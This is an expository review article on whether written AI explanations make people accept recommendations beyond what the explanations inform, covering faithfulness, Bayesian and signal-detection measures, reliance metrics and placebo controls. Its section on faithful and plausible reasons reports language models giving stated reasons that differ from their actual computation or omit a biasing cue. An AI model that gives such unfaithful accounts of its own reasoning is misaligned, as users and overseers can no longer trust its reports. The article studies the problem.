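# Do Narrative and Conversational Explanations Make People Accept AI Recommendations Beyond What They Inform?

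## AI recommendations and the reasons given with them

An AI recommendation is an answer or course of action that an AI system proposes to a person who makes the final decision. For example, a doctor may get a recommendation about a scan, a loan officer about an applicant, or a viewer about a film. Many systems give reasons for their recommendations, and since the arrival of large language models (text-generating systems such as GPT-4 and Claude), those reasons are often written in fluent prose. Researchers study how these explanations affect people's decisions. An explanation can help a person judge whether a recommendation is right, but it can also make them more likely to follow the recommendation regardless of whether it is right.

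*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with screeners at MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that connects social ventures with funding. A screener has two and a half minutes to pass or fail an application to a health challenge. One criterion is whether the application is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. In one situation, the screener sees only GPT-4's recommendation, such as "fail", which some studies call black-box advice. In the other, the screener also sees a paragraph of about 200 words explaining the recommendation. It might point out that the application names no partner clinic, describes the product only in general terms and doesn't say who would pay for it.

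Suppose the screener reads the AI's paragraph and fails the application. The screener may have overlooked that the application names no clinic, then checked after reading the paragraph and confirmed it. Or the application may name a clinic further down, and the screener didn't check because the paragraph read like the work of a careful colleague. The log shows the same decision in both cases. The question is how often, and by how much, written reasons raise agreement with an AI system beyond what the information in them warrants.

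The informational content of an explanation is what a given reader learns from it that bears on whether the recommendation is correct, so it varies from reader to reader. A screener who had already noticed the missing clinic learns little from the paragraph. If the paragraph still changes the screener's decision, the cause is probably its confident tone or the mere fact that a reason was given.

In this research, acceptance is the share of cases in which the final decision follows the recommendation. Overreliance is acceptance of recommendations that are wrong. An explanation is legible if a reader can easily follow and check it, and persuasive if it raises acceptance, whether or not the recommendation is correct. The two are easy to confuse because short, clear sentences make an explanation both more legible and more persuasive. But giving a page reference for every claim makes an explanation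 more legible while also making it easier to reject when the claims are false.

### Kinds of explanation

Many explanations of a machine-learning model's output contain no prose. A feature attribution, for example, gives each input a score for its part in the result. SHAP, a widely used method, divides the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for a given case among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30 per cent against an average of 10, SHAP might attribute 12 of the 20 percentage points to low income and 11 to missed payments, and subtract 3 for a long record of employment. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP and a related method, LIME, as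 simple models that predict how the complex model behaves around a given case.

With images and text, the scores usually appear as highlighting, such as a warm-coloured patch on an X-ray or a few coloured words in a review. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most to the model. The claim can be tested, since deleting the highest-scoring words should change the output.

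A system can also show similar examples, such as three applications from last year's round that had the same sort of gap and all failed. The reader then has to work out how the examples are similar to the current case and whether the similarity matters.

Scores and highlights take some skill to read, so several research groups have used language models to turn them into narrative explanations, which give the reasons for a recommendation in connected prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems. XAIStories puts SHAP results into story form. Explingo uses one language model to write the narrative and another to grade it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The grading is possible because the scores exist separately from the narrative, which can be checked against them. *From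 Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) warns that the language model may over-interpret the scores, leave some out or invent causal claims, and recommends tight prompts, fixed output formats and a separate verification step.

GPT-4 both judged the application and wrote the paragraph of reasons on the MIT Solve screen, which was not based on scores of this kind. The researchers prompted it to reason step by step and then give a probability that the application met the criterion. They counted anything below 75 per cent as a fail. GPT-4 generated the reasoning and the probability in one continuous run of text. When a chatbot continues this process over several turns by answering a user's objections, the result is a conversational explanation.

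### Faithful and plausible reasons

A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the preceding text. When asked why it gave an answer, it generates the kind of text that people write when they explain such answers. This process does not require the model to inspect the computation that led to the answer, and Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it has access to that computation.

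Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. Researchers at Anthropic traced the model's internal activity and found that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one it had used.

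Reasons can shape the answer if they come before it, as in the MIT Solve prompt, because the model then generates the answer from text that includes them. Lane and colleagues point this out, but still call the rationales plausible narratives that give no real insight into how the model works. Reasons that come first can still leave out what influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper on models' written reasoning, reviews evidence of models that followed a biasing cue in the question, then gave other reasons for the answer without mentioning the cue. On this evidence, reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, give more faithful explanations than other models, though these are still far from perfect.

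Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual grounds. Because that belief has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could receive. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful measures only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Plausibility also varies with the rater. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

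A model's explanations of its own decisions can be informative. Mayne and colleagues reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. In their test, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations improved prediction for all 18 models studied, and by more than explanations from outside models did, even stronger ones. Some explanations were still badly misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

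The observers in that test were language models, and each task had two possible answers, so the result doesn't establish that a hurried human reader would extract the same information. It does support treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg had urged this because they expected that strictly faithful explanations would never be found.

Faithfulness also differs from usefulness. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give the example of a film recommended because people with similar tastes liked it. "It is a funny comedy" was not the system's reason, but it may be what a viewer needs to know to choose well. Similarly, if the application really names no clinic, the screener learns something relevant from GPT-4's paragraph, even if the missing clinic played no part in the recommendation. A faithful explanation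 can also accompany a wrong answer. If the paragraph truthfully attributed a "fail" to the applicant's awkward English, the screener would have an excellent reason to overrule that recommendation.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader can check. A screener with the application open can check the paragraph against it, regardless of how the system produced the paragraph. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly propose that decision-makers treat a model's reasons as arguments to evaluate. Someone without the time or expertise to check the case has to infer from the stated reasons whether the system's actual grounds were sound, and that inference fails if the stated reasons were not the actual grounds.

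### Persuasion as an aim and as a danger

Persuasion was a goal of AI explanations before language models existed. The expert systems of the 1980s applied hand-coded rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, and their explanations often just listed the rules that had led to the conclusion. Non-experts found these hard to follow. Even so, Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) note that Buchanan and Shortliffe, writing about expert systems, included acceptance and persuasion among the goals of explanation, along with debugging and education.

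Research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, includes persuasion among the aims of an explanation. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims: to show how the system works (transparency), let users tell the system it is wrong (scrutability), build trust, help users decide well (effectiveness), help them decide faster (efficiency), make the system more pleasant to use, and convince users to try or buy something (persuasiveness). They warn that these aims can conflict, since an explanation that oversells a film can persuade users to watch something they won't enjoy. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, reviewed 217 studies and found that transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness, while a number of papers focused on persuasiveness. They found no stated purpose in 21 of the studies.

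*Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes persuasiveness as an aim that mainly serves providers, such as online sellers, and does not require the explanation to reflect the model honestly. Others in the field have objected to that aim. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), Balog, Radlinski and Petrov repeat Bilgic and Mooney's older maxim that an explanation should help the user make an informed judgement, not "sell" the item.

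*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) separates descriptive explanations of machine-learning models from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as true to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. In Herman's example, a researcher approximates a complex model with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and cuts it from 40 levels to ten because nobody could take in the full tree.

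Herman saw a danger in how researchers choose between explanation methods. People understand and trust a model better when it matches what they already believe. If those beliefs are mistaken, a method may score well with human judges because it matches them. Journals then publish the high-scoring methods, other researchers copy them, and the field drifts towards what people like to hear. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of the field, repeated the warning that relying on human ratings can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

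However, Herman uses "persuasive" broadly, to cover both the shortened tree, which a reader can follow and check, and an explanation that flatters the reader's prejudices. Shortening the tree makes it less accurate but easier to read, and it doesn't necessarily make anyone more willing to accept a wrong answer. Herman's remedy partly accounts for the difference between these two kinds of explanation. Researchers would first build the most accurate explanation they can and then adapt it to its audience, so that anyone can see how much accuracy the adaptation lost.

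Language models removed the labour of writing persuasive prose. Designers once had to write templates or pay people to compose explanations, but Lane and colleagues generated the recommendations and reasons for their whole experiment with 240 prompts, five for each of 48 applications. As Marusich and colleagues observe, a language model can make its explanation more persuasive without being any more confident in its answer, so readers can no longer take confident prose as a sign of accuracy. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that demand for user-friendly interfaces favours plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of faithful ones.

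### What institutions want from explanations

Organisations that use AI recommendations ask for reasons partly for oversight. The person who signs off on a decision is responsible for it and, one study in Nunes and Jannach's review argues, should therefore be able to explain it. A second motive is contestability, the ability of the people affected to challenge a decision. A rejected applicant who knows the grounds can dispute them or repair the application. Jannach and colleagues point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which aims to give people more transparency and additional rights where an algorithm alone decides. A third motive is trust, since staff may ignore the system altogether if they don't trust it. Designers have tried to build trust through explanations since the first expert systems.

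These aims require different kinds of explanation. To contest a decision, an applicant needs the real grounds for it, since a merely plausible reason may lead them to spend months fixing the wrong problem. Oversight requires reasons that a supervisor can check and sometimes reject. Providing either kind of explanation may reduce trust. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that greater transparency need not raise trust if it reveals undesirable behaviour. An explanation that does win the supervisor's trust may weaken oversight, because people tend to check less closely what they already believe.

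If acceptance rises after an organisation adds written reasons to its system, staff may be overruling fewer good recommendations or catching fewer bad ones. The organisation can't tell which without knowing which recommendations were wrong. For a question like whether an application deserves a reviewer's time, there may be no agreed answer to check them against.

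## Measuring acceptance and telling persuasion from information

When the right answer is known, researchers can count how often people follow correct and incorrect recommendations. They also need a standard to compare these counts with, since a useful explanation should change some decisions. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, provides such a standard.

### How far an explanation should move a reader

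Suppose a reader knows that an AI system is right in 80 per cent of cases. The reader goes through the explanation of one recommendation looking for a flaw, such as a claim that the case file contradicts. If e stands for what the reader notices, Bayes' rule gives the belief the reader should end up with:

P(right | e) = P(e | right) × P(right) / [P(e | right) × P(right) + P(e | wrong) × P(wrong)]

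P(e | right) is how often the reader would notice e in explanations of right recommendations, and P(e | wrong) is how often they would notice it in explanations of wrong ones. If the two are equal, they cancel out and the belief stays at 80 per cent. This happens with smooth prose if the language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore measures how informative e is.

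Suppose this reader finds a flaw in 10 per cent of the explanations for right recommendations and in 50 per cent of those for wrong ones. Out of 100 recommendations, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and the reader finds no flaw in the explanations for 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The reader's belief that a recommendation is right should therefore rise from 80 to 88 per cent (72 of 82) after finding no flaw, and fall to 44 per cent (8 of 18) after finding one. Averaged over all 100 cases, the belief is still 80 per cent.

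Suppose the reader accepts a recommendation only when more than 85 per cent sure of it, and otherwise orders another test. Without explanations, the reader is always 80 per cent sure and never accepts. With them, the reader accepts 82 recommendations out of 100, of which 72 are right and 10 are wrong. Those 10 are half of all the wrong recommendations, so overreliance has risen from zero to 50 per cent, although the reader has made no error of reasoning. A threshold of 85 per cent suits someone who loses about 5.7 times as much by accepting a wrong recommendation as they gain by accepting a right one. The 10 losses therefore equal about 57 gains, fewer than the 72 actual gains, so the explanations have left the reader better off.

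Higher acceptance, even of wrong advice, therefore doesn't prove that an explanation persuaded people more than its information justified. A rise in average confidence in the recommendations is better evidence. If readers know that the system is right 80 per cent of the time, but are on average 90 per cent sure of its recommendations after reading the explanations, nothing in the explanations can justify the extra 10 points. Good explanations should make readers surer of some recommendations and less sure of others, leaving the average at 80 per cent.

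The excess can come from readers overrating their own checking rather than from the prose. If the reader in the example caught half of wrong recommendations but thought they caught 90 per cent, they would be 97 per cent sure after finding no flaw, and their average belief would rise to about 85 per cent. The explanation would still have raised belief by more than it warrants, but the remedy would be to show readers how much they miss, and plainer wording might not help.

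The test also assumes that the reader's initial belief was accurate. Suppose a reader thinks the system is right only 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 80. With the same flaw rates, this reader should be 73 per cent sure that a recommendation is right after finding no flaw in the explanation and 23 per cent sure after finding one. Flawless explanations turn up more often than the reader expected, so their average confidence rises to 64 per cent, and this rise is justified. A reader who noticed the pattern over many cases would also raise their estimate of the system's overall accuracy, which would increase their confidence further.

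Some professionals reject correct AI advice when their trust in the system is low. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had doctors diagnose 30 cases each from written symptoms. For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI system's diagnosis and stated confidence, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68 per cent of the system's correct diagnoses, against 40 per cent at other times. When it was high, they accepted 26 per cent of its misdiagnoses, against 8 per cent when it was lower. The study also tested giving supporting explanations when trust was low and reasons for doubt when it was high. Across its tasks, which also included science questions for lay people, this cut wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by up to 38 per cent. Pushing readers towards acceptance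 can therefore correct a mistake when they already trust the system too little.

Researchers should compare readers' average belief with both their initial belief and the system's actual accuracy. But a reader whose belief rises from 60 to 75 per cent may have responded to a confident tone and moved closer to the system's accuracy by luck. To rule this out, researchers need a control group that reads a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing relevant to the case.

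### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Most experiments record only whether people accept each recommendation. From this, researchers can calculate the share of right recommendations that people accept, H (for "hits"), and the share of wrong ones they accept, F (for "false alarms"). They can then use signal detection theory to convert H and F into measures of discrimination, which is how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and of general readiness to accept.

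The theory supposes that each recommendation leaves the reader with an impression of how good it is. Impressions of right recommendations form one bell curve and impressions of wrong ones another, of the same width but centred lower. The reader accepts whenever the impression is above some cutoff. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

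d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of right recommendations and 50 per cent of wrong ones has a d' of about 1 and a c of about −0.5. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting recommendations. A d' of 0 means the person accepts wrong recommendations as often as right ones.

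Subtracting F from H can mislead, because the gap can change even when the reader's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones does not. A reader with a d' of 1 and a neutral cutoff accepts 69 per cent of right recommendations and 31 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same reader becomes much more willing to accept recommendations, with c at −1 and d' still at 1, the figures rise to 93 and 69 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

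A criterion shift doesn't prove persuasion either. The careful reader who began accepting at 88 per cent certainty went from no acceptances to an H of 90 per cent and an F of 50 per cent, a large shift in c. But that reader also gained a d' of about 1.3 from the explanations. The suspicious pattern is a lower c with no gain in d', which means people accept more without getting better at choosing what to accept.

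A recent experiment on used cars comes close to this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria each to judge whether the asking prices in 16 car listings were reasonable. Participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had settled the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75 per cent of them. Half of the participants also read a short written explanation. Independently of that, half saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Participants who received both explanations and extra verdicts saw a separate explanation for each verdict.

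Participants accepted right advice 74.6 per cent of the time in the two groups with explanations, pooled, and 69.9 per cent in the two without. They overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, so acceptance of wrong advice (F) was 62.3 per cent with explanations and 60.0 per cent without. d' was therefore about 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without, and c was −0.49 and −0.39 respectively. The same calculation for each group gives the following.

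| What participants saw | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The top two rows most directly address what a written reason adds to a bare recommendation, and d' hardly changes there. Most of the pooled gain in d' comes from participants who saw three verdicts, for whom adding explanations meant adding three. The gain may also be noise. Mishra and colleagues tested whether explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong advice and found no significant difference (they give p as .404 in one place and .387 in another). Even if every decision were independent, the pooled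 rise of 0.08 in d' would have a margin of error of about ±0.19, and all the wrong advice concerned only 16 cars. The shift of 0.10 in c barely exceeds its margin. The results are therefore compatible with a modest improvement in discrimination but don't establish one.

Showing the separate verdicts had a clearer effect. It raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent and cut overrides of wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. On those figures, d' stays at about 0.3 while c falls from −0.36 to −0.51. The effect came from listings where the two verdicts agreed, for which seeing the agreement raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so by Bayes' rule agreement should not have made people more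 likely to accept the advice. Participants could not have known this, and outside the laboratory two agreeing assessments often do deserve more belief than one. However, both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share the same mistake.

Measuring only accuracy would have hidden this. Participants gave the right answer 61.8 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's verdict and 66.9 per cent when they saw everything, and the benefit of explanations was statistically significant. But the AI was right in three-quarters of cases, so anyone who accepted more of its verdicts, right and wrong alike, would be right more often. A participant who accepted every verdict without reading it would have scored 75 per cent, higher than any of the four groups. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same increase in acceptance would have made their decisions worse.

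### Recording a first answer

Acceptance also includes cases where the recommendation changed nothing. A screener who had already decided to fail an application and then sees GPT-4 recommend "fail" counts as having followed the AI. In the used-car experiment, H and F also mix participants' opinions of the car with their opinions of the advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, get round this by asking for a decision before the advice appears and another afterwards. They then set aside every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. Two measures describe the remaining cases:

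Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who used advice perfectly would score 100 per cent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the AI's advice scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse.

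Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9 to 69.5 per cent). They conclude that the highlighting did more than make people rely on the AI more often, since that would also have lowered self-reliance significantly.

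They also take the high self-reliance in the group without highlighting as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same figures suggest that people mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI recommended, because they switched almost as often in cases where switching hurt (28.1 per cent) as in cases where it helped (29.6 per cent). With highlighting, the rates were 30.5 and 38.9 per cent. The gap is about 7 points wider, which favours the explanations, but each of the four rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement could easily be chance.

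In other experiments, the two measures move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that included similar examples with explanations that scored the input features, and with no explanation. Examples raised relative AI reliance by somewhere between 0.3 and 32.9 points compared with feature scores, meaning people gave up more of their wrong answers. They lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 points compared with no explanation, meaning people also gave up more of their right answers, as one would expect from a criterion shift.

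Recording a first answer has drawbacks. It discards most of the data. If a person and an AI system are each right three times in four, and their errors are unrelated, the person will be wrong and the AI right in only about 3 cases in 16. Recording a first answer may also change behaviour, since people may defend an answer they have committed to. But when Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, they found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered first and those who saw the AI's prediction straight away. People can still be equally accurate while accepting the AI's recommendations at different rates. Also, many real users never form an opinion before they look at the recommendation.

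Researchers have not agreed on names for these outcomes either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) collects schemes that label a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". The review finds little research on whether the measures are valid across fields. Anyone comparing studies has to check which cases each rate includes.

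### Beliefs, tastes and trust

The Bayesian test concerns beliefs, which researchers can infer only roughly from whether people accept or reject recommendations. Experimenters can instead ask people how likely each recommendation is to be correct. People's answers are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the recommendations they rate as 80 per cent likely to be correct are correct. Comparing the average answer with the system's accuracy shows whether explanations have made people too sure, and comparing answers for correct and incorrect recommendations shows whether people have learned to tell them apart. Experiments often ask for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but researchers can't tell whether a rating of 5 is too high because it isn't a probability.

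People may also exaggerate, and the payment scheme can discourage that. Under a proper scoring rule, a person expects to do best by reporting what they believe. A common rule sets a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct recommendation as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that a recommendation is correct expects a penalty of 0.16 if they say so and 0.17 if they say 90 per cent.

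Measuring beliefs can't replace measuring decisions, however. In the re-arrest experiment, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and no fixed rule linked the two. They also performed better with probabilities. An explanation could leave someone's stated belief sensible and still change their decision, so an experiment on persuasion needs to measure both.

With films and books there may be no right answer to check a belief against, but people can report how much they liked what they chose. In 2005, Bilgic and Mooney proposed a test in which the user rates an item after reading only the explanation, then tries the item and rates it again. If viewers expect to give a film four stars after reading why the system recommends it, but give it three after watching, the explanation led them to overestimate it by one star. The two ratings should match for each film, because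 an average gap of zero could also come from overestimating half the films and underestimating the rest. The explanation may also influence the second rating, since someone told to expect a witty script may find it wittier.

Many studies skip these measurements and ask people how much they trust the system. Trust is an attitude, and people act on advice for other reasons too. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes trust, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from acting on that party's advice. It cites earlier work in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

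Trust questionnaires can miss changes in how much people rely on AI. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, although relative AI reliance differed by 9 points. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those people spent less time examining its answers than the others did and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement they had in front of them. They also felt better understood, but general trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups.

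Reported trust only partly predicts behaviour, even where the two are correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. Their answers correlated at 0.26 with how often they used its explanations, and people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. The doctors' ratings in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment were correlated with their later decisions, so ratings may help to identify who is likely to accept too much or too little. But ratings can't show whether an explanation gave people good grounds for accepting, because a single rating covers both right and wrong advice.

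### What an explanation is worth

A designer who knows that people accept wrong recommendations still needs to know how much harm this does and whether a better explanation could prevent it. Researchers can address both questions with decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. They assign a value to each outcome and compare people's decisions with those of an ideal reader, who draws every correct inference from the same material. The ideal reader's results show how much people could have gained from that material. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) points out that this comparison does not assume real people reason like the ideal reader.

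Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this comparison to split people's losses into two parts. For example, suppose a person and an AI system disagree on ten yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in six, and the case files contain enough to tell which six. The ideal reader follows the AI in those six and gets all ten right. The actual person follows it in seven cases, five where it is right and two where it is wrong, and gets seven right. Someone who followed the AI in the best seven cases would get nine right. The person therefore loses one correct answer by following the AI too often, which the researchers call reliance loss, and two by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

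The researchers applied this method to a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with AI help. Explanations had improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal reader would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from misjudging which recommendations to accept, so making everyone more sceptical would hardly have helped. The main calculation assumes an ideal reader who can work out every case in the data, which exaggerates discrimination loss, although the researchers report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

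The value of an explanation also depends on the decision. The reader who accepts a recommendation only when more than 85 per cent sure it is right gains a good deal from explanations, because without them they would accept nothing. If a wrong acceptance did only as much harm as a right one did good, the same reader would accept everything without explanations, for a net gain of 60 per 100 cases. Explanations would let them reject the 18 recommendations with visible flaws, raising the net gain to 62. A reader willing to accept at 40 per cent would gain nothing from explanations, because they would still be 44 per cent sure of a recommendation after seeing a flaw.

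Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this into a procedure for testing explanations. They first prove that an ideal reader who has the case and the AI's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from those two and can't add any information about the right answer. Explanations can help only because people overlook things in a case or don't know what they mean, as when a paragraph draws a tired screener's attention to a missing clinic.

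The researchers first calculate how much better an ideal reader would perform with the full case than with only the frequency of each answer. This gain is the most that any explanation could help a reader extract from the case. They then run a pilot in which people decide without explanations, and calculate how much of the gain those people miss. Finally, they randomly assign people to see explanations or not and measure the difference in performance. If people in the pilot already used most of the information in the case, an explanation can add little, and any rise in acceptance it produces must come from something other than that information.

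Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when readers can use them to verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues reply that a signal can help even when people can't use it to verify anything about the case. For instance, telling people how often the system is right may prompt them to make better use of their own knowledge. Both papers reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which people who saw the system's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a heat map of influential words.

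The same experiment shows why higher accuracy doesn't rule out persuasion. Compared with showing only the AI's verdict, heat maps improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. Another group saw randomly chosen words highlighted. The highlighting told them nothing about the review, yet their accuracy improved by 7 points (confidence interval 3 to 10), and they accepted the AI's verdict more often than people who saw no highlighting. The AI was much better than the participants at spotting fakes, so anything that made them agree with it more would also have made them more accurate.

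## Building a comparison that isolates the wording

Lai and Tan might have attributed the whole benefit of their heat maps to the information in them if they had not included a group that saw random highlighting. The effect of information is harder to isolate in written explanations, because a paragraph of reasons differs from a bare recommendation in several ways. It contains facts, has a tone, takes time to read and shows that the system has reasons. To find out which of these affects decisions, researchers need to compare the paragraph with texts that share some of its features and lack others.

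Suppose again that GPT-4 recommends failing an application to MIT Solve because it names no partner clinic, describes the product vaguely and doesn't say who would pay. Researchers could show screeners any of the following instead of GPT-4's paragraph.

| Control | What the screener sees | What a comparison with the original paragraph measures |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only the word "fail" | The effect of the whole paragraph |
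| Placebo | "This application falls short of the standard for the next round" | The effect of having relevant reasons |
| Mismatched explanation | A paragraph about a different application | The effect of having reasons that fit the case |
| Same facts without prose | A table with entries such as "Partner clinic: none" | The effect of connected prose |
| Stronger wording | The same three gaps, described as "glaring" and "fatal" | The effect of tone |
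| Different length | The same three gaps in 50 words instead of 200 | The effect of length |
| Misleading reasons | An equally fluent paragraph that defends a wrong verdict | How much the truth of the reasons matters |

### No explanation

Most experiments use a recommendation with no explanation as the control. This suits an organisation deciding whether to add explanations to its system, because it measures the effect of the explanation as a whole. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the tone, and it can be misleading if other parts of the display change along with the explanation.

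In Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an AI assistant taught people chess tactics by recommending moves. Whenever it explained a move, the rest of the screen briefly blurred. People who got no explanations could play faster and with fewer interruptions, and the researchers suspect that annoyance at the interruptions cancelled out any satisfaction the explanations gave.

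Marusich and colleagues made their explanations appear word by word, to encourage people to read them, and showed the answer buttons only at the end. The display paused for a quarter of a second on a quarter of the words, so a 160-word text took about ten seconds to appear. People who saw a bare prediction could answer at once, while those given an explanation of that length had about ten more seconds to look at the case, which could change some decisions whatever the text contained.

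### Placebo explanations

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz's *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people at a university copier in New York and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60 per cent agreed when given no reason, 93 per cent when given the empty one and 94 per cent when given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42 per cent agreed when given the real one.

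The experiment is weak evidence that any reason will do, although popular accounts often cite it as proof. Each of the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people. In *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) calculates that the 33-point gap in agreement between people given no reason and people given an empty one has a standard error of 14 points. For small and large favours together, the gap is 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. Gelman adds that in such a small study only a huge difference can be statistically significant, so a significant result probably exaggerates the effect. Similar copier experiments in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) did not reproduce the original result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening.

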